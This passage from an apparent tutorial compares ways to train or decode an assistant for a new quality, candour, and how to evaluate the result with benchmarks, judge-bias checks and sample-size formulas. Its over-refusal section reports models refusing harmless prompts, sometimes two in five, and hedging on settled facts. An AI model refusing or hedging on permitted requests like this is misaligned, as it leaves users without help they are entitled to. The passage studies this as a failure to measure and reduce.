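| MORA | Training on fused prompts and new responses | 96.5 | 79.1 | 86.67 |

Plain DPO came last of the seven methods, 4 points behind MOD, so training alone isn't enough to beat decoding-time control. The three best methods all used a model to write new responses. MO-ODPO and RSDPO-W did this without MORA's fused prompts and still beat MOD by 14 points. That leaves about 5 points of MORA's lead over MOD for features specific to MORA, or 6 if MORA's average is recalculated from its two columns, which gives 87.84.

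The test is stronger evidence for good training data than against decoding-time control. Every method started from the same model, but only MORA used the fused samples, and Llama Guard again both labelled MORA's pairs and scored the harmlessness test. The appendix describes the settings of most other methods but not MOD's, so it's unclear how much effort went into tuning it. MOD could also combine models trained on MORA's data, and the test doesn't show which approach would then do better.

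A fairer comparison would hold the data and settings constant. *LLMdoctor* (2026) does this for some of its baselines. The specialist models it merges and its single-objective DPO models use the same 10,000 training examples, learning rate and $\beta$.

MOD also dates from 2024, and newer decoding methods may do better. *Swiss-Knife* (September 2026) presents a method that lets an operator change the required mix of qualities while the system is running. The method scored 0.797 on a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against 0.750 for the best of five other methods, and had the lowest refusal rate.

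### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest decoding-time method doesn't touch individual tokens. In *best-of-N*, the model writes $N$ complete answers and a scorer picks one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, extend it to two dimensions by giving each answer the score

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

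where $r$ is the reward for helpfulness, $c$ is the cost of harm and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of harm. The developer sets a limit on average cost instead of guessing $\lambda$. The method samples answers to a small set of prompts and estimates the average cost at different prices. Raising the price never raises the expected cost, so a binary search quickly finds the price that meets the limit.

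The shop could define a penalty for overconfidence as 5 minus the candour score, then subtract $\lambda$ times that penalty from helpfulness. Answer A about the bicycle chain has a helpfulness of 4 and a penalty of 4, so it scores $4-4\lambda$. Answer B has a helpfulness of 3 and no penalty, so it scores 3 and beats A once $\lambda$ is above 0.25. Answer C, with a helpfulness of 5 and no penalty, beats both whatever the value of $\lambda$, but only if the model writes it. If one answer in ten is candid, eight samples will include at least one candid answer 57 per cent of the time.

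Best-of-N did better than the token-level methods that Chittepu and colleagues tried, and came close to models tuned directly on preference data. The safety limit applies to the average answer, so a dangerous answer can still get through. Meeting the limit also depends on the calibration prompts resembling what customers ask. For token-level methods, the calculated penalty is only a heuristic, because the theory applies only to complete responses.

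### Mixing data against merging models

Developers merge models after training but before deployment. In the simplest method, *Reward Soup*, they train one model for each quality and take a weighted average of the models' parameters. The models need the same architecture and normally the same starting point, or the average would be of little use.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the fairest comparison of merging with data mixing. Both methods started from the same two models and drew on the same ten preference datasets. For mixing, they trained one model with DPO, choosing the data by rules of thumb, a reward model's scores or Hummer's measure of conflict. For merging, they trained five models on differently labelled parts of the data and combined them. The table gives the average relative improvement across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

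| Method | Llama-3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing by rules of thumb | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Mixing by reward-model scores | 7.68 | 1.21 |
| Mixing by Hummer's measure | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Reward Soup | 9.60 | −0.16 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

TSVM breaks the changes in each layer into components, keeps the largest and adjusts them so that changes from different models interfere less. RESM, the method Yang and colleagues propose, adds weights based on unusually large parameter changes and keeps a different number of components in each layer.

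They conclude that merging is better than mixing data, but their tables support this only for some merging methods. On each of the two models, only three of the twelve existing merging methods they tested beat the best data mix, and only TSVM did so on both. A developer who picks a merging method without testing it would probably do worse than one who mixes data carefully.

On Llama-3, three quarters of RESM's lead over the best mix comes from harmlessness, and all of that comes from OR-Bench, the refusal test, where RESM scored 69.3 and the mix 50.1. On Salad-Bench, the other safety test, RESM scored 89.9, below both the starting model (91.2) and the mix (92.1). RESM scored higher than the mix on honesty (58.2 against 55.6) and slightly lower on helpfulness. RESM may therefore suit a team that mainly wants fewer needless refusals better than one that mainly wants to prevent dangerous answers.

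Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their three-dimension test. TSVM beat plain sequential DPO in all four settings, by 3 to 13 points, while simple averaging beat sequential DPO in only one, by 0.2 points. Merging can therefore outperform ordinary training, but the merging method matters as much as the choice between merging and training.

### Preference vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, combine new training with merging. Their method also uses preference pairs in an unusual way, because it trains on each pair in both directions:

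1. Start with a model $\theta_{\text{base}}$ that can follow instructions.
2. Train a copy with DPO on the pairs for one dimension. This gives $\theta_+$.
3. Swap the chosen and rejected responses, then train another copy of the base model. This gives $\theta_-$, which has learned to prefer the worse response.
4. Subtract the second model's parameters from the first's. The result is the *preference vector*, $\phi = \theta_+ - \theta_-$.
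5. Repeat for each dimension, then add the vectors to the base model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \eta_i\,\phi_i$$

The coefficient $\eta_i$ sets the strength of dimension $i$. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the shop's base model, 0.53 after training on its candour pairs and 0.48 after training on the reversed pairs. The difference between the two trained values is 0.05. Multiplying it by the strength and adding the result to the base value gives 0.55 at a strength of 1 and 0.525 at a strength of 0.5. The addition takes seconds and needs no GPU. The finished model is the same size as the original, so each answer takes as much compute as before.

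Liang and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, with a strength of 1 for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives GPT-4o's scores out of 10 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the share of harmless questions it refused, and the training time on eight H100 GPUs. The two DPO baselines need only one training run. BFPO combines both qualities into one ranking. DPO-safe-first ranks the more helpful response higher if both are safe, and the more harmless one higher otherwise.

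| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Refused (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 | 19 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5 | 1 |
| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 | 4 |

Preference vectors produced the most helpful model, and it was much safer than the models from the two methods that use a single DPO run. Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF produced even safer models, but these refused about twice as many harmless questions. GPT-4o also rated preference vectors the most helpful on a smaller Llama model and on Mistral, though Reward Soup remained the most harmless on both.

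Human evaluators ranked answers to 100 questions and saw a larger difference in helpfulness. Preference vectors won 77.5 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons, against 38.4 for Reward Soup and 31.8 for Safe-RLHF. On harmlessness, preference vectors won 52.2 per cent, behind Reward Soup's 58.6 and Safe-RLHF's 55.0. The evaluators were student volunteers in computer science and engineering, so they may not judge helpfulness as the shop's customers would.

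Some of the advantage over Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF probably comes from DPO rather than from subtraction, because both use reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors from models trained with PPO, the reward models scored the Llama 3.1 model as safer and more helpful, but it refused 69.8 per cent of harmless questions. The vectors were also unstable, as helpfulness vectors from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.257, compared with 0.999 for DPO.

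It's also unclear how much the reversed pairs add. Without them, the same model's reward fell from 3.25 to 1.27 for harmlessness and from 2.00 to 1.45 for helpfulness. But subtracting the reversed model also makes the parameter change larger. The two training runs moved the parameters in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.71 for helpfulness. If both changes are equally large, their difference is about 1.85 times as long as either one. The ablation kept the strength at 1 throughout, so scaling up the ordinary vector might work as well. The shop could easily check this by trying a strength of 1.85 before it pays for the second training run.

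### Adding honesty and counselling

The extension to new dimensions is more relevant to the shop. Liang and colleagues added one vector for honesty and another for psychological counselling. They trained the honesty vector on UltraFeedback's honesty labels, which cover recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty, and so are close to what the shop means by candour. The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with reward models scoring its outputs. Scores are comparable only within a column.

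| Vectors added to the base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same, with counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same, with honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Adding the honesty vector raised the honesty score by 1.52, reduced harmlessness only slightly and improved helpfulness. This suggests that a developer can add a trait like honesty without retraining the earlier dimensions. But adding the counselling vector pushed honesty below the base model's score, possibly because supportive answers express more certainty than they should. With all four vectors, every score was above the base model's but below the best in its column.

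A measure of interference between the vectors rose from 0.41 with two dimensions to 2.33 with four, so although each new vector is easy to add, a large set of them needs to be tested together. The behaviour changed smoothly as the strengths varied between 0 and 1, and scores peaked near 1 when both strengths rose together. Liang and colleagues found that value by trying several and have no general method for setting it.

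### What each route asks of a developer

| Route | What it needs | To add a dimension | To adjust it later | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on new pairs | Trainable weights and pairs, ideally with some old data | One training run | Train again | None |
| Training with tags or weights in the prompt | Scores or a reward model for every dimension | Usually retrain on all dimensions | Change the prompt | A few input tokens |
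| Preference vectors | Trainable weights, and pairs for each dimension | Two training runs and a subtraction | Change a number and reload the model | None for a fixed setting |
| Best-of-N | A scorer and finished answers | A new scorer and some calibration | Change the price $\lambda$ | $N$ answers, plus scoring |
| Token-level control | Token probabilities, and opposed prompts or trained guides | From a few prompts to a training run | Change a weight for each answer | Two or more model runs per token |

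The reloading in the third row becomes a problem if every customer has different settings. Gupta and colleagues point out that recombining weights for each query takes more compute as the number of objectives and possible settings grows. They compared their prompt-conditioned model, MO-ODPO, with merged specialists at the same total training time. Merging two specialists trained with online DPO gave the highest reward on each objective and a very wide range of behaviour. MO-ODPO still achieved better combinations of the two rewards, because each specialist scored poorly on the reward it wasn't trained on.

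Training and merging change the model's weights, so the added candour is present wherever the model runs, although later training can erode it. A decoding rule works only in products that run it. If the shop moves its assistant to a new app and forgets the rule, the old overconfidence returns immediately.

If the shop replaces its base model, it would need to train a new preference vector, because a vector fits only models with matching parameters. It could reuse the models trained for MOD or GenARM if the tokenizer matches. The preference pairs work with any model, but their responses would no longer be on-policy. The shop therefore has good reason to keep the prompts, the rubric and the scores for each dimension, even if it chooses a route that doesn't train the assistant.

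### When training repays its cost

Suppose a training run costs \$500, ordinary generation costs \$0.20 per million tokens, and a decoding method quadruples the cost of generation, as MCA roughly would with three dimensions and a joint adversarial prompt. The decoding method then costs \$0.80 per million tokens, which is \$0.60 more. With $F$ for the cost of training, $c$ for the ordinary price per million tokens and $k$ for the multiple, the break-even point in millions of tokens is

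$$\frac{F}{c\,(k-1)} = \frac{500}{0.20\times 3} \approx 833$$

Training is cheaper above about 833 million generated tokens. A shop that gives 200 answers of 300 tokens a day generates about 22 million tokens a year, so it would take 38 years to break even. A company that gives 100,000 such answers a day would break even in four weeks.

The prices are invented, but the formula shows which details matter. A preference vector needs two training runs, so at \$500 each it breaks even at 1,667 million tokens. Best-of-8 costs eight times as much as one answer, which lowers the break-even point for a single training run to 357 million tokens, excluding the cost of the scorer. A rule that changes every month needs a new training run each time, and at 22 million tokens a year the shop would never recover the cost.

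The cost of the pairs affects the comparison only if the decoding method doesn't need them. MCA needs only a few scored answers, so in a comparison with MCA, building a dataset for \$700 would raise the cost of training to \$1,200 and the break-even point to 2 billion tokens. GenARM needs candour pairs too, so the \$700 cancels out. Part of the training cost also cancels out, because GenARM has to train a reward model.

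For a small shop, then, saving on token costs is a weak reason to train a model. Avoiding longer waits could be a better reason, since a customer notices when an answer takes three times as long. Another could be avoiding the risk of running the assistant somewhere without its decoding rule.

### A decision procedure

A developer can work through these questions in order. The answers can differ between dimensions of the same assistant.

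1. *Are the weights closed?* Merging and most token-level methods are then impossible. Start with written instructions, and add best-of-N if they aren't enough, because it needs only finished answers. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (2025) presents a related method for models without access to weights, designed for only one or two queries per answer. If the provider offers tuning on preference pairs, new data is still an option.
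2. *Is the new rule only a trial?* Control it at decoding time, even if the weights are open. The shop could run its candour rubric as a best-of-4 scorer for two weeks and have the mechanics read the selected answers. If they find that the rubric rewards hedging, the shop can fix it that afternoon without undoing any training. If the trial works, the sampled answers and their scores can become training pairs.
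3. *Will users choose their own settings?* Train on conditional preferences if the choice is simple and legitimate, such as short or detailed answers. For two or three fixed versions, separate merged models also work. Use decoding weights if users need fine adjustments and traffic is low enough to afford them. Don't let users adjust anything that should always apply.
4. *Is the quality a permanent requirement?* Train it into the model with new pairs, mixed with old ones to protect what the model already does well. Try a preference vector if the old data is gone or if the developer expects to add more dimensions later, and compare it with a simple DPO run before adopting it.
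5. *Does the trained model still fail in ways that a scorer can catch?* Keep the training and add decoding-time control for those failures.

Training and decoding-time control work well together. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combined a reward model that guides decoding with a form of DPO that gives each objective its own output layer. Together they reached a wider range of good trade-offs than either did alone. Guided decoding helped most with mathematics, where a program can check the answer, while training had already brought large gains in helpfulness and honesty. The extra output layers added little overhead. With two of them, the model generated 66.7 tokens a second instead of 67.0 and used 7 per cent more memory.

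Candour is closer to honesty than to arithmetic, so this favours training for the shop. The shop answers yes to the fourth question, because it never wants its assistant to guess about brakes, and it already has the pairs. After training, it could use best-of-4 only for questions about brakes. If those make up 5 per cent of messages and their answers are of average length, the total cost of generation rises by 15 per cent. Using best-of-4 for every question would raise it by 300 per cent.

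## Testing whether the dimension was learned and the old ones kept

Suppose the shop has trained its assistant on the 6,000 candour pairs mixed with 6,000 old ones. The loss has fallen, and the model ranks nearly all the training pairs correctly. That doesn't tell the shop how the assistant will answer new customers, so it has to compare answers from the old and new versions. A sensible order for the tests is:

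1. *The new dimension on unseen prompts.* Both versions answer the prompts that the shop set aside before it generated any pairs. The shop should add some recent customer messages, because its rewritten prompts may share a pattern that real ones lack.
2. *Every old dimension.* Helpfulness, safety and general skills each need a separate score, not an average.
3. *Cases where the new quality should not show.* For candour, these are settled questions, such as which way to turn the left pedal.
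4. *Requests for different levels, if the model is adjustable.* Every setting should go through every test, and so should the model with no setting. CPO's headline average came from choosing the best tag for each test, which a live assistant can't do.

The shop should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. It might require the new version to beat the old one in at least 60 per cent of candour comparisons and 45 per cent of helpfulness comparisons, and to hedge on fewer than 2 per cent of settled questions.

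### Too much of the new quality

A model can learn a quality and then apply it where it doesn't belong. After safety training, this is called *over-refusal*. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse more harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. The equivalent for candour is an assistant that hedges about settled facts, such as saying that a bicycle's left pedal "probably" unscrews clockwise.

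OR-Bench, the refusal test in the STAGE and RESM comparisons, is one of several public tests of over-refusal. Another, XSTest, matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) combines OR-Bench with two others, PHTest and FalseReject. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and a version of it for longer conversations. Some of XSB's unsafe prompts are safe prompts with the detail that made them safe removed, much like the shop's brake questions with and without the pad thickness. For assistants that retrieve documents, *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, which tests whether harmful text in those documents makes a model refuse a harmless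 question.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, XSTest and two other benchmarks. The table gives some of its OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts answered unsafely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |

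Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to many harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of unsafe answers was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one can tell almost nothing about a model's vulnerability from its refusal rate. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. It was also measured across different models, so it doesn't show that one model can become safer without refusing more. Developers need to measure both rates regardless.

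Recent commercial models still show the problem in some areas. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, it described Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

Combining the two rates into one number can be misleading. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything scores 0.67, the same as a model that refuses half the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones.

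A yes-or-no label also misses mild cases. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer, through hedging and partial refusal, to a complete shutdown. The shop could grade hedging on settled questions in the same way, from a plain answer to one that sends the customer to a mechanic for a fact the assistant has. A checklist would make the grades more consistent. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) gives its judge specific questions about each preference a response should leave out. The shop's judge might check whether the answer casts doubt on the fact and whether it adds an unnecessary warning.

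### A judge unrelated to the training data

If the judge that labelled the candour pairs also grades the final test, it may give the assistant higher scores for learning the judge's preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem in *Preference Leakage*, their term for a judge's bias towards a model trained on data from that judge or a related model.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write responses to the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each set of responses, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The leakage score for two models is

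$$\text{PLS}=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right),\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},\quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent and the other student 40 per cent, the score is 20 per cent. With students based on Mistral 7B, the average score over two benchmarks was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger Qwen student, so the bias is common but does not appear in every pair of judges.

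For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the data.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

These scores come from supervised training. With DPO the score was only 5.2 per cent, a drop that Li and colleagues attribute to the training method. But the large models only labelled pairs of responses in the DPO run, whereas they wrote the responses in the supervised run, so either difference could explain the drop. The shop's own model wrote many of its candour answers, so its case is closer to the DPO run. Even a score of 5.2 per cent corresponds to win rates of about 52.6 and 47.4 per cent from the two judges, a gap large enough to hide a small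 loss.

Leakage is hard to notice or remove by prompting. The judges identified their own students' answers at close to chance. In a separate check against human labels, a debiasing prompt slightly increased the bias, from 17.8 to 18.3, while calibrating the judge on held-out examples reduced it to 7.3.

Most later studies test the simpler question of whether judges favour their own answers or those of their model family, and they disagree about the size of the effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding the names does not remove it.

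In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models without letting any judge assess its own output. A judge from the same family still raised a model's support by 6.7 percentage points. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that written criteria don't remove the bias, even when a program can check them, as with whether a text contains commas. The bias was worse in direct comparisons than in separate scoring, and a panel of five judges reduced but didn't eliminate it.

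In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the measured self-preference is ordinary uncertainty. A judge that can't solve a problem may also struggle to assess answers to it. When they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one, the judge often voted for that answer too, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports no significant self-preference after controlling for quality.

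*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports the null result closest to the shop's case. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data for two small coaching models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of five judges. No judge met the paper's criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data, but the test used only 200 scenarios, so it could have missed a small bias.

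The size of the bias is uncertain, but an unrelated judge usually costs no more than a related one, so it should be the default. *CoEval* (2026) requires every judge to come from a different vendor than the model under test. The shop should also exclude judges from the vendors of any models that wrote, revised or labelled its pairs. Using two judges from different vendors is better still, because a gain that appears in only one judge's scores is suspect. Tong and colleagues, for instance, repeated STAGE's main comparison with a second scorer. Judges from different vendors may still not be independent, since one company's model may have been trained on another's output.

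### Comparisons that allow for length

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and candour training can make answers longer. The correction in AlpacaEval 2.0, from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(a+b\,\Delta+c_x)$$

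Here $a$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $c_x$ is the effect of the prompt. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the corrected win rate. Suppose that, on a typical prompt with $c_x=0$, the shop's new version has $a=0.1$ and its extra length adds 0.3. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60 per cent, but the corrected rate is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52.5 per cent, so most of the apparent gain came from length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

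The correction can fail if one version always writes longer answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the regression needs some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. They suggest prompting the models for shorter or longer answers when either kind is missing.

Some extra length is useful. A candid answer about brake pads needs a sentence on how to measure them, and the length correction removes any credit for that sentence. The shop should report win rates with and without the correction, and check length separately on settled questions, where answers don't need to be longer.

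### What people should check

The mechanics should read a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one or how the judges voted. A random sample shows how often the judges are right. A second sample, drawn from cases where the judges disagree, is better for finding faults but can't be used to estimate an overall rate.

People also disagree with one another. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs, then excluded one of them under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.482. DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the experts' agreement with one another. This standard is sensible, but they haven't yet applied it, and a fairly poor judge could meet it on a small sample. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate has a margin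 of error of up to 10 points.

### How many prompts settle a small difference

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. If each comparison ends in a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{805}}\approx 0.035$$

Suppose the new assistant wins 48 per cent of helpfulness comparisons with the old one, with a confidence interval of 44.5 to 51.5 per cent. The interval includes 50, so the 2-point shortfall may be noise. It also includes values below the shop's limit of 45, so the test hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss of helpfulness.

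A margin of 2 points needs 2,401 prompts. Even then, if the true win rate were 48 per cent, about half of all such tests would fail to detect the fall. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that takes this into account. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the result on a single prompt. For a direct comparison near 50 per cent, $v$ is 0.25, so a 2-point fall needs about 4,900 prompts. If the shop instead measures a success rate for each version and subtracts one from the other, the number depends on whether both versions answer the same prompts.

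| Comparison | $v$ | Prompts to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| New version judged directly against old | 0.25 | 4,900 |
| Two success rates, different prompts | 0.50 | 9,800 for each version |
| Two success rates, same prompts, correlation 0.5 | 0.25 | 4,900 |
| Two success rates, same prompts, correlation 0.8 | 0.10 | 1,960 |

Using the same prompts is an easy way to gain precision. Miller recommends it, though one of his examples understates the benefit. His inputs give a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 727 questions instead of 969.

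With only 300 held-out prompts, the smallest fall the shop can reliably detect in a direct comparison is about 8 points. Generating several answers to each prompt reduces the noise, but only to a limit. In an example where difficulty varies evenly, Miller shows that four answers per prompt halve the variance of a model's score, and that no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

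Rewritten versions of the same question add less information than the same number of independent prompts. For example, if 800 test prompts consist of 200 questions in four versions each, and results within a question have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 320 independent prompts. The margin of error grows from 3.5 to 5.5 points.

Rare failures are hard to measure precisely. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gave refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.08 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Opus 4, with margins of 0.09 and 0.07 points, so the difference could be chance. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports a rise in refusals from 1.33 to 1.86 per cent on 913 prompts, which is about five more refusals and could also be chance. If the shop's assistant hedges on none of 200 settled questions, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, which is within the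 shop's limit of 2 per cent. A single hedge would raise that upper bound to about 2.4 per cent.

Testing many old dimensions also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent even if nothing has changed. The shop should repeat any failed test on fresh prompts before it retrains. It should also repeat the training with another random seed if it can, because these margins don't cover differences between training runs.

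### From a symptom to the step to revisit

Once a problem shows up on fresh prompts, its pattern often points to the step that caused it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on training pairs, no gain on unseen prompts | The model learned a superficial cue or memorised repeated pairs | Response generation, then the number of repetitions |
| Longer answers on every prompt | The chosen responses were usually longer | Response generation: add short candid answers and long overconfident ones |
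| Hedges on settled facts | Too few settled questions, or a rubric that rewards any doubt | Prompts and rubric |
| Good scores from one judge only | Preference leakage, or that judge's own bias | Choice of test judge, then the labels |
| Judges agree, but the mechanics don't | The judges share a bias, or the rubric lacks a rule | Rubric and human check |
| Candid but unhelpful answers | Conflicting pairs reward candour at the expense of help | Labels: replace these pairs with answers that have both qualities |
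| Old skills lost after the last stage | Too few old pairs in that stage, or the wrong reference model | Training schedule |
| Candour barely moves, while helpfulness holds | Old pairs still reward overconfidence | Audit and relabelling of the old data |
| Different settings give nearly the same answer | Too few pairs whose winner changes with the instruction | Conditional pairs |
| A small fall that disappears on fresh prompts | Noise | Size of the test set |
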